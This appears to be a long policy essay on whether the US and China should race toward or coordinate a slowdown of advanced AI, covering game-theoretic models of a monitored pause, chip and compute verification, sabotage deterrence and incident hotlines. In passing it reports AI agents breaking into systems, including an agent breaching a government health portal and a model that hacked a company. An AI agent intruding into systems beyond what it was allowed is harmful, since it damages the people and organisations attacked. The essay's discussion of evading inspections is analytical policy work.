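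Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea of an AI race with China spread. By January 2025, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China. Transformer traces this partly to a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations, including Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The idea should be checked because some of the people who promoted it had something to gain, but they may still be right about China.

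Spending figures are more direct evidence, and they don't suggest that China is putting everything into a race. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. But Brookings also reports that Chinese laboratories are short of chips and money, so their spending may reflect those limits more than their intentions.

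Other evidence suggests China is at least trying hard to catch up. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation "groundless". China has also objected to safety measures that might stop it from catching up. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Rendall and his co-authors themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

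There is strong evidence that China is competing vigorously, but only weak evidence that it has a national project to build superintelligence first. The two would look much alike from outside while China is behind, because a country trying only to catch up needs the same chips, researchers and copied model outputs as one trying to win. A secret program might not appear in public evidence, and what officials said in 2025 may not reflect what they think after the incidents and breakthroughs of 2026.

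The difference affects which agreements China would accept. A country that mainly wants to avoid domination might welcome a deal that left both sides about equal, but it would be much less interested in one that froze an American lead.

### What do Chinese officials and experts say?

Chinese commentators have accused Americans of wanting such a freeze. Four days after Amodei called for a slowdown, the state-run newspaper Global Times published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). The article quoted several Chinese experts who thought that Amodei and the US officials who rejected his proposal both aimed to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the proposal "a packaged narrative for capital to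 protect its own interests".

These experts had some grounds for suspicion. In his essay, Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, and The Straits Times quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". But someone who fears Chinese dominance can also sincerely fear misaligned AI. Ma also predicted that no company would slow down. Anthropic has since postponed training its next model, although its American competitors did not join it.

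Chinese officials have been less hostile to safety cooperation than the newspaper's experts. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the slowdown proposal by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development of AI. Later that month, President Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to ensure AI was "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After an earlier summit in May, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

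None of this commits China to slowing down, but it suggests that Chinese leaders might be more willing to discuss how to keep AI under control than how to limit its capabilities. Rendall and colleagues therefore want the United States to share solutions to alignment with China. The United States once shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing solutions would also show good faith without requiring anyone to agree to a pause first.

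### How long could an agreement last?

Gan studies whether monitoring could hold an agreement together without much good faith. He assumes the harder of the two games, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would gain by secretly restarting its research. In his example, each country gets these payoffs before paying for monitoring:

- 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other country does not respond in time
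- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances.

If monitoring reveals a secret advance in time, the other country resumes its own research and both get 1.0. A country considering cheating must therefore choose between a certain 2.5 if it complies and a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0 if it cheats. It will comply if the chance of discovery in time is at least 32%, because at 32% the average payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

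An agreement also depends on the cost of monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so it will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring. An agreement is possible only when monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs less than that.

Verification gets harder as the pause goes on. Both countries stop capability research but keep adding chips, so a secret program that starts later can move faster. Inspectors then have less time to discover it and must search harder to have the same chance of finding it. The table shows what happens when the follower is tempted to cheat.

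| Months into the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Most each country will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost of inspections reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, when a secret program would need 6.9 months to catch up. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections, even though the visible gap between them has not changed.

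If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold through month 31.8. Gan's game stops applying at that point, because he assumes a planned pause of 36 months, which would then end before a country that cheated could catch up. The cutoff therefore doesn't mean that cooperation breaks down. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree.

Gan assumed almost every number here, including how much each country values survival and control and what it costs to develop AI or monitor a rival. He assumed that governments expect a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. He also assumed that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, that inspectors have 12 months to discover cheating by the leader, that chips double every six months, and that a country can respond to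 cheating immediately.

Small changes to these inputs can shorten the agreement a great deal. It would last 10.9 months if either a country needed two months to restart its research or chips doubled every three months. If the follower got only 41% of its initial progress from drafting, rather than 81%, the agreement would last 2.5 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, too quickly for any agreement at Gan's original monitoring cost. A deal between equals may be fairer and therefore more attractive to China, but it leaves both sides less time to react.

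Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious defeat. In his example, a follower that cheated from the start would pass the waiting leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first. If only the final winner mattered, the leader would have little to fear from such cheating.

A more dangerous race can make the agreement harder to enforce. When Gan replaces the governments' expected risks with those of his main scenario, a race becomes so dangerous that the leader would at first rather let a rival cheat than restart its own research. Monitoring then deters nobody, because the leader's threat to respond isn't believable. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can then last from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

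Even when monitoring deters a country that calculates as Gan assumes, it may not reassure its rival. With a 32% chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If both countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring at the start of the pause, a cheating follower would still have about a 51% chance of success. A cautious government might refuse an agreement on those terms. Both countries could also still end up racing in Gan's game, so monitoring in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, where each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

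Some terms could make the agreement last longer. If the follower promised to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors could confirm it, cooperation would be safer and the agreement would hold through month 25.5. The countries could also agree to stop adding chips. Gan doesn't consider this option, but in his model the agreement breaks down because a secret program would get faster as the pause went on, and a freeze on chips would prevent that.

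### What would inspectors check?

One of the most detailed proposals for an agreement is Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary of the main terms, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is open to scrutiny.

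Chips are the easiest part to check because they are physical objects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. Chips that securely report their own location could reduce the number of visits.

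Counting declared chips would miss any hidden ones. Plan A aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power. In Gan's model, research speed depends on the square root of computing power, so a secret project with the remaining 1% could work at about a tenth of the speed of a project with all of it. Over a five-year pause, it would complete roughly six months of full-speed research, not counting any speedup from its own better AI. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

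Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to limit how many calculations anyone may use to train a model, while leaving people free to use existing AI. The same chips can do both, so inspectors have to tell training from ordinary use. One way is to restrict the connections between racks of chips, because training a large model usually requires racks to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does.

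Inspectors could also record what goes into and out of the chips and rerun a random sample of the work. If they reran one computation in a thousand, they would catch, on average, about a thousand of the million forbidden computations a cheat might need. Sampling therefore works well against large training runs, even if inspectors check very little of the work. But the inspectors might learn trade secrets or read users' private messages, so the equipment would have to confirm the result without revealing the contents.

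*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could probably verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. This estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. One version would require building special verification hardware and installing it in data centers. That timeline is encouraging for an agreement in 2029, but a government that wanted to slow down in early 2027 would have to rely mostly on visits, cameras and intelligence agencies.

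Better algorithms are a longer-term problem. If developers keep learning to train strong models with fewer chips, dangerous projects will eventually be small enough to hide. Some readers of *AI 2040* objected that publishing research would make this worse by spreading a breakthrough to everyone. Others replied that if only the two governments knew about an extremely efficient algorithm, each could secretly use it against the other. Publishing research makes it harder for the governments to cheat but easier for everyone else to build the technology. The plan also tries to slow algorithmic progress, which is probably necessary for a pause as long as five years.

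Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A pays too little attention to politics. Monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule, but it cannot give either country a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Countries would also have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and the original declarations, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

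Gan's game partly explains why countries would stay in a pause, since each keeps gaining more from it than it pays for monitoring. But that can change without anyone breaking a rule, which supports Friedman's worry. Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Gan also leaves out the harm that inspections might do to a country's security, which could make them a much greater burden than the equipment and staff alone.

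Enforcement has received less attention. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for penalties and suggested severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions threaten a country's future trade, so they might not deter one that expected to dominate the rest of the world within a year.

### Could threats of sabotage work instead?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of enforcement that does not need a treaty. Each country would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks, and as a last resort through physical attacks. They called this mutually assured AI malfunction, after mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other in retaliation. A country that expected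 its project to be disabled would have little reason to join a race.

Such threats might also strengthen a treaty. In Gan's game, a country caught cheating still gets a payoff of 1.0 from the race that follows. If sabotage reduced that payoff to zero, a 22% chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating, and the agreement could last just over 30 months instead of 18.9. This calculation ignores the risk of sabotage starting a war.

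The critics worry most about war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important AI projects to become much better protected, partly because AI can find and fix flaws in their software. They also note that even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government that wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence in a particular data center might attack a nuclear power.

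The threat also works only if each government believes the other considers superintelligence dangerous enough to attack over. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that leaders think this way now, since many would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, though they think the risk of war would be much greater if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. The threat may therefore become more believable as the time to slow down calmly runs out, and be most believable when a frightened government has only days or weeks to decide.

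Sabotage could delay dangerous AI, but probably not permanently. Once developers can train dangerous AI with less hardware, or spread the work across many places, there may be no single target to attack. Countries that spend years preparing to disable each other's AI may also build systems designed to fight and gain power, which could make misalignment worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that countries would probably want AI that favors their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much deterrence would add to this danger.

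The risk that deterrence leads to nuclear war should be weighed against the same risk from the race it might prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not know which is riskier, and they leave open whether countries should pursue deterrence. They are more confident about cooperation, because limited inspections agreed to by both sides are unlikely to start a war. The two strategies can also interfere with each other. A country planning to sabotage its rival's data centers will find it hard to persuade that rival to let inspectors into them.

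### What have governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have taken only small steps. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI between the two governments (South China Morning Post, 2026). On September 20, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

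The two governments had not explained what counts as an AI incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Three experts told VOA when it might be needed. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use it. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

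A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese power station, a prompt warning might persuade China that it was not an act of war. But each government would have to know about an incident before it could warn the other. Triolo says both countries would need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents. Even then, a warning could come far too late, because a company may not discover an incident for months, as happened at Anthropic.

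The channel does not slow AI development, and Trump has shown little interest in going further. VietNamNet quotes him as saying that the two leaders spent little time on AI and that the United States would not share its advances because it was so far ahead. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. Trump announced "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi again in November but gave no details. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify them. Neither country would have to promise a pause to start that work, and both would have more options if they later wanted one.

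## Why might people give either frame too much or too little weight?

American officials have spoken far more about beating China in AI than about slowing down with it. In 2021, Karnofsky thought many people would gravitate toward the competition frame by default, for reasons he did not consider good. Critics of the 2026 slowdown proposals suspect instead that companies and researchers exaggerate the need for caution because it suits them.

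### Why Karnofsky thought people would overrate competition

Karnofsky gave these reasons in his Cold Takes essay:

- People get more excited about helping the good guys beat the bad guys than about helping everyone avoid an accident.
- They are too confident about which countries, companies or people are the good guys.
- Speeding up a favored country or company is lucrative and exciting, while urging caution is much less so.
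- The dangers that caution addresses are abstract. It is easier to feel afraid of a frightening rival than of ruining the long-run future through haste, and misaligned AI sounds like something out of *The Terminator*.

Recent American opinion doesn't fit the first reason well. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in 10 adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about half of those surveyed considered promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. But people can rate a goal as important without getting excited about it, and by then the Hugging Face attack had been in the news for weeks. Many Americans also hold both views at once. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)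 found that most wanted to slow AI down but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China, which are compatible goals only if China slows down too.

Evidence of overconfidence about the good guys is harder to find, because a researcher would need to know which developers eventually behaved well. Karnofsky's own organization, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million, and some of OpenAI's researchers later left to found Anthropic because OpenAI's pace alarmed them. The grant does not prove overconfidence, since a funder can support a company it has doubts about, but the departures show how hard it is to judge which developers are responsible.

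There is much better evidence that the race has been lucrative. Transformer reports that Scale AI and the software company Palantir pushed for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China, and both won large defense contracts. In 2017, Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centers. Anthropic's critics point out that caution can be profitable too.

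Because the caution frame resembles science fiction, people can dismiss a danger before anything has happened and then overestimate it afterwards. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Jordan Schneider suggests that the Hugging Face attack became famous because it matched 40 years of stories about rogue AI. Jasmine Sun adds that journalists had dismissed earlier warnings as speculation until a real attack on a company changed their minds. Nathan Lambert, the third participant, thinks people are now reading too much into it. He was not very surprised that a model told to hack had hacked, and he considers human extinction "a very, very big jump" from there.

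### Are governments especially prone to racing?

Karnofsky later became more worried about governments than about the public. In Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, he imagines someone trying to convince a friend that AI could be extremely powerful, and therefore dangerous if built carelessly. The friend grasps the first point, which is simpler, and rushes off to help the right country build powerful AI before anyone else. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in several significant cases, but he gives no examples that others could check.

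He thought officials, particularly in national security, were most likely to react like the friend. In his view, they are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and less interested in dangers, such as pandemics, that threaten their own country only because they threaten the whole world.

American officials and politicians have said a good deal that supports this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that company representatives often appealed to national rivalry, and that several senators then took up the link between unrestricted AI development and American values.

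Officials do not seem to relax when they believe China is well behind. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) includes a clip of Bessent saying China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States wants to keep its lead. In another, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

But governments have also acted on shared dangers. The same administration set up a channel with China for AI incidents and asked companies to let it review new models. Public speeches may also exaggerate how much officials care about rivalry, because the need to beat China is an easy argument to make to Congress. As Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

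### Six perceptions of China's progress

Ordinary Americans are more pessimistic than Bessent about the US position in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Yet every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI's index.

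In December 2026, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, examined six perceptions that make China seem to be catching up or winning. Three concern the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its results (commercial success, the use of open-weight models, and how widely people adopt AI). She thinks people mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities, and a few striking examples for what is typical.

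Electricity is a good example of a resource that people mistake for a capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and AI needs a great deal of it. Qian replies that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity and that China has less of it per person. Neither fact is strong evidence against a Chinese advantage, since the government could give data centers priority over factories. Her better argument is that China doesn't have enough advanced chips and memory to turn extra power into extra computing. This is convincing if a slowdown lasts only a year or two, but if China learned to make enough good chips, its electricity could become a large advantage.

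The perception that AI talent is returning to China rests more on examples than on overall numbers. Several prominent researchers have returned from the United States to lead Chinese AI work, including the chief executive of Moonshot. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of chips leaves researchers less able to try new ideas.

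These figures are good evidence against a mass return, but they leave out researchers who trained in China and never left. Qian also mentions that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. This could mean that DeepSeek is short of people, or that it does a lot with very few.

China's supposed advantage in data is weaker still. Surveillance gives the government plenty of raw data, but developers now depend more on specialized data for the later stages of training. Qian cites an estimate that these stages accounted for 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would reach 55% by late 2026. China's industry for producing this specialized data is young, and Chinese laboratories still buy some of it abroad.

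However, China is strong in open-weight models. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford University points out that some users need a strong model they can run on their own machines without the developer's permission. For them, China may be ahead. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese ones. This does not contradict Qian, because a slowdown at the frontier mainly threatens America's lead in the capabilities of the best models.

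Correcting these perceptions might not change many people's policy views. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, accepts that American laboratories are ahead and still wants the United States to widen its lead.

### The missile gap

The United States has wrongly believed before that it was behind a rival. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. American intelligence soon forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of such missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

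American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so nobody could rule the forecast out until satellite photographs became available. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10–25 launchers for these missiles. The true number was even lower, and the United States was ahead.

The US Air Force had made some of the highest estimates of the number of Soviet missiles and stood to operate many of the new American ones. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, where technology companies do much of the lobbying about China. They compare this with past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

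The mistaken belief in a Soviet missile lead contributed to an American lead, and probably to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Kennedy sped up American missile programs in early 1961, before the estimate was corrected, and kept building afterwards. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for American superiority.

Governments can also underestimate a rival. In 1949, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Sputnik was a real achievement that surprised many Americans.

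Chinese AI is easier to check than Soviet missiles were, in that anyone can test a Chinese model on the day it comes out. A secret project, though, would be as hard to judge as Soviet missile sites were before satellites. The mistaken belief in a missile gap is therefore a reason to fund good intelligence on China and to ask who produced each estimate, but it does not show that China is behind.

### Can talk of a race create one?

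Transformer warns that describing AI as a race with China could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Chinese leaders who hear Americans say that the winner will dominate the world may spend more, share less and treat safety proposals as traps. American officials would take this as proof that they had been right.

A game-theory paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, models part of this process. It varies the gap between two countries, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. As the advantage of winning grows, an agreement makes sense in fewer situations. Bessent has said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", and a Chinese official who believed him would have little reason to accept second place.

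There is also some direct evidence, though it is only an anecdote. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

China's published plans add to doubts that it is racing toward superintelligence. Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, which concerns the use of AI across the economy, does not mention artificial general intelligence, and that its latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage arguing that the actual race is mostly between American companies.

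However, by Transformer's own account, the American fears behind the talk of a race began in 2017, after China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States has also imposed export controls, and if China starts racing, its leaders may be responding to those rather than to speeches. In that case, softer language alone would not stop them. The prophecy argument is therefore a good reason for officials to avoid exaggeration, but they should not expect China to slow down because of it.

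### Who gains from slowing down?

Advocates of caution can have interests of their own. When Amodei proposed his slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks replied on X that Anthropic and OpenAI together led the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling them to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He said that if they insisted on their preferred rules first, he would take it as a bid for regulatory capture.

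*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as an industry co-opting the rules to serve private interests over the public interest. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how this might happen in AI through audits, a fixed cost that a large company can absorb more easily than a small one. For example, a $10 million audit would take 20% of the revenue of a company earning $50 million a year, but only 0.1% of the revenue of one earning $10 billion.

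Amodei had already answered this charge on X, in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. He said Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. For example, it supported California's SB 53, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The smaller company in the example would therefore pay nothing, while one just above the threshold would pay 2%, which is annoying but unlikely to ruin it. Townhall's example of an exposed competitor is Meta, which made more than $60 billion in profit last year and can easily afford audits.

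Amodei also said on X that pacing hurts the business interests of frontier companies. This fits poorly with his September essay, where he promised that coordination would let these companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant that they would not lose any advantage to each other, though they might lose some to smaller companies that kept going.

The evaluators' independence is a more serious problem. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and its criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that it can be independent. Still, a government that relied on a few evaluators with such ties would struggle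 to convince skeptics.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei means what he says but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf doubts that evaluators working at the company's offices would stay independent. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them, he expects they would eventually apply for jobs there. If they earned the same, the money would probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He adds that supervisors inside banks have influence only because the government requires them.

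Amodei's November proposals partly answer this, since they would legally require evaluators and let an authority block dangerous models. They do not settle who should pay the evaluators. If a public agency paid them from a levy on all frontier developers, they would depend less on any one company.

Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks since Sacks challenged it to slow down alone. Critics were not impressed, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) repeats a joke that Amodei's essay should have been called "We Must Regulate My Competition". Sacks has interests too, and Transformer lists him as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

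### Do people who study catastrophe overestimate it?

People who think AI might end the world are more likely than others to make a career of preventing that. The field's average estimate of the danger may therefore be too high, even if everyone in it reasons carefully.

Suppose 1,000 people look into the risk of catastrophe from AI. Nine hundred of them put the chance at 2%, and 100 put it at 30%, so the average is 4.8%. If half of the worried group go into AI safety, but only one in a hundred of the others do, the field will have 50 worried people and nine relaxed ones, with an average estimate of about 26%. A newcomer who surveyed only the field would overestimate how worried people tend to be after looking into the question.

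The 4.8% figure could still be wrong, because the people who went into the field have spent much longer on the question, and some of the others may have dismissed it after little thought. Frontier companies' staff may also be too optimistic, because people who consider the work too dangerous may never join, or may leave.

People who work on AI risk disagree widely about how large the risk is. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. The estimate someone hears can therefore depend as much on which experts they ask as on which field they consult.

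Labels do not help settle how much weight each frame deserves. Amodei has complained about people who think about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and use language reminiscent of science fiction. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls this an ad hominem attack, one aimed at people rather than their arguments. That seems fair as far as it goes, since a prediction can sound religious and still be correct. Comparing researchers' predictions with what AI systems later did would be a much better test.

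### What can caution overlook?

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a slowdown delays cures, some people will die who would otherwise have lived, but nobody will be able to identify them. An AI accident is much easier to see because it has identifiable victims whom journalists can interview. Officials may therefore be too willing to accept delay, however much harm it does.

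The benefits of caution are also hard to see, because if a slowdown prevents a catastrophe, nobody will be able to point to the people it saved. And the benefits of AI are sometimes visible, since companies advertise them and many Americans told CBS News that they expect medical breakthroughs.

Advocates of caution may also count too much on restraint from rivals. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports that people often tell him America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Many of them begin by saying that they are not experts on China. People who confidently expect China to cooperate may know just as little about it.

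Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks China takes AI risk seriously and is planning a lot of regulation, but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Some advocates hope that a serious accident would bring the two countries together. Schaefer thinks an accident might change China's approach to releasing open-weight models, but its response to COVID-19 suggests to her that it would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

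Amodei's plan allows for the possibility that China won't slow down, but The New Indian Express criticizes it for relying too much on chip controls. In the KU Leuven model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops a follower from rushing to overtake a leader that has paused, but cutting the follower's chip supply does not. Sharing evidence of danger with China might therefore do more to bring about a slowdown than Amodei's plan suggests, if China believed the evidence.

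### What can a motive show?

Someone can have a selfish reason for saying something true. A smoke-alarm company profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. A selfish motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but rejecting the claim because of the motive is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

A developer's motive for warning about its own model can make the warning useless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer then warns that it is. If the developer would give the warning 90% of the time when the model was dangerous and 30% of the time when it was not, you should raise your estimate to 25%. If it would give the warning 90% of the time either way, because warnings attract attention or favorable rules, your estimate should stay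 at 10% rather than fall.

Motives matter most when people have to take someone's word. Sacks admits he cannot see what Anthropic and OpenAI see in their laboratories. If the companies say an unreleased model is frightening, their interests are relevant, and outside evaluators who can examine the model are worth paying for. The same is true when an official cites secret intelligence about a Chinese project. But anyone can check the premises of a public argument. Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value because he can look for weaknesses in the proposal without questioning Amodei's sincerity.

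It can also be hard to tell whether people's interests shaped their beliefs or the reverse. Aschenbrenner's fund profits from an AI boom, but someone who sincerely expected one would probably invest that way. A researcher who depends on grants for AI safety may have chosen that work because they already thought the danger was great. Funding is also an unreliable guide to opinions. Open Philanthropy is the main funder of Transformer, which criticizes the idea of a race with China, but it also funded two of the research groups that Transformer says helped to shape President Biden's policy of containing China.

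The biases toward each frame affect different people, so they do not necessarily cancel out. A defense ministry probably has more staff who fear falling behind than who fear misaligned AI, and the reverse is probably true of an AI safety institute. Each could ask a few people from the other to review its forecasts before acting on them, and record who turned out to be right.

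## How can the two frames be weighed against each other?

The frames conflict most when an action would help a preferred country or company to lead but would also make a catastrophe more likely. A simple calculation can show how much added risk would be worth accepting. The numbers below are illustrative and cannot settle which frame is right, but the calculation shows which facts and values the answer depends on.

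### An illustrative comparison

The calculation uses four quantities:

- **r**, the chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone, whoever leads. Its value is 0.
- **q**, the chance that the preferred actor leads.
- **G**, the value of the future if there is no catastrophe and the preferred actor leads.
- **B**, the value of the future if there is no catastrophe and a rival leads.

The expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

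(1 − r)(B + q(G − B)).

For example, if r = 0.10, q = 0.6, G = 100 and B = 40, a future without a catastrophe is worth 76 on average. The 10% chance of catastrophe lowers the expected value to 68.4.

Now suppose that speeding up raises q by Δq but also raises r by Δr. The expected value becomes (1 − r − Δr)(B + (q + Δq)(G − B)). Subtracting the original value shows that speeding up pays only if

(1 − r − Δr)·Δq·(G − B) > Δr·(B + q(G − B)).

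The left side is the gain from a better chance of leading, which counts only if there is no catastrophe. The right side is the extra risk multiplied by the value of the future that people would have had anyway.

If speeding up raises the preferred actor's chance of leading by 15 percentage points, from 60% to 75%, the most added risk worth accepting is:

| Value if the rival leads (B) | Largest added risk worth accepting |
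|---|---|
| 80 | 2.8 points |
| 40 | 9.5 points |
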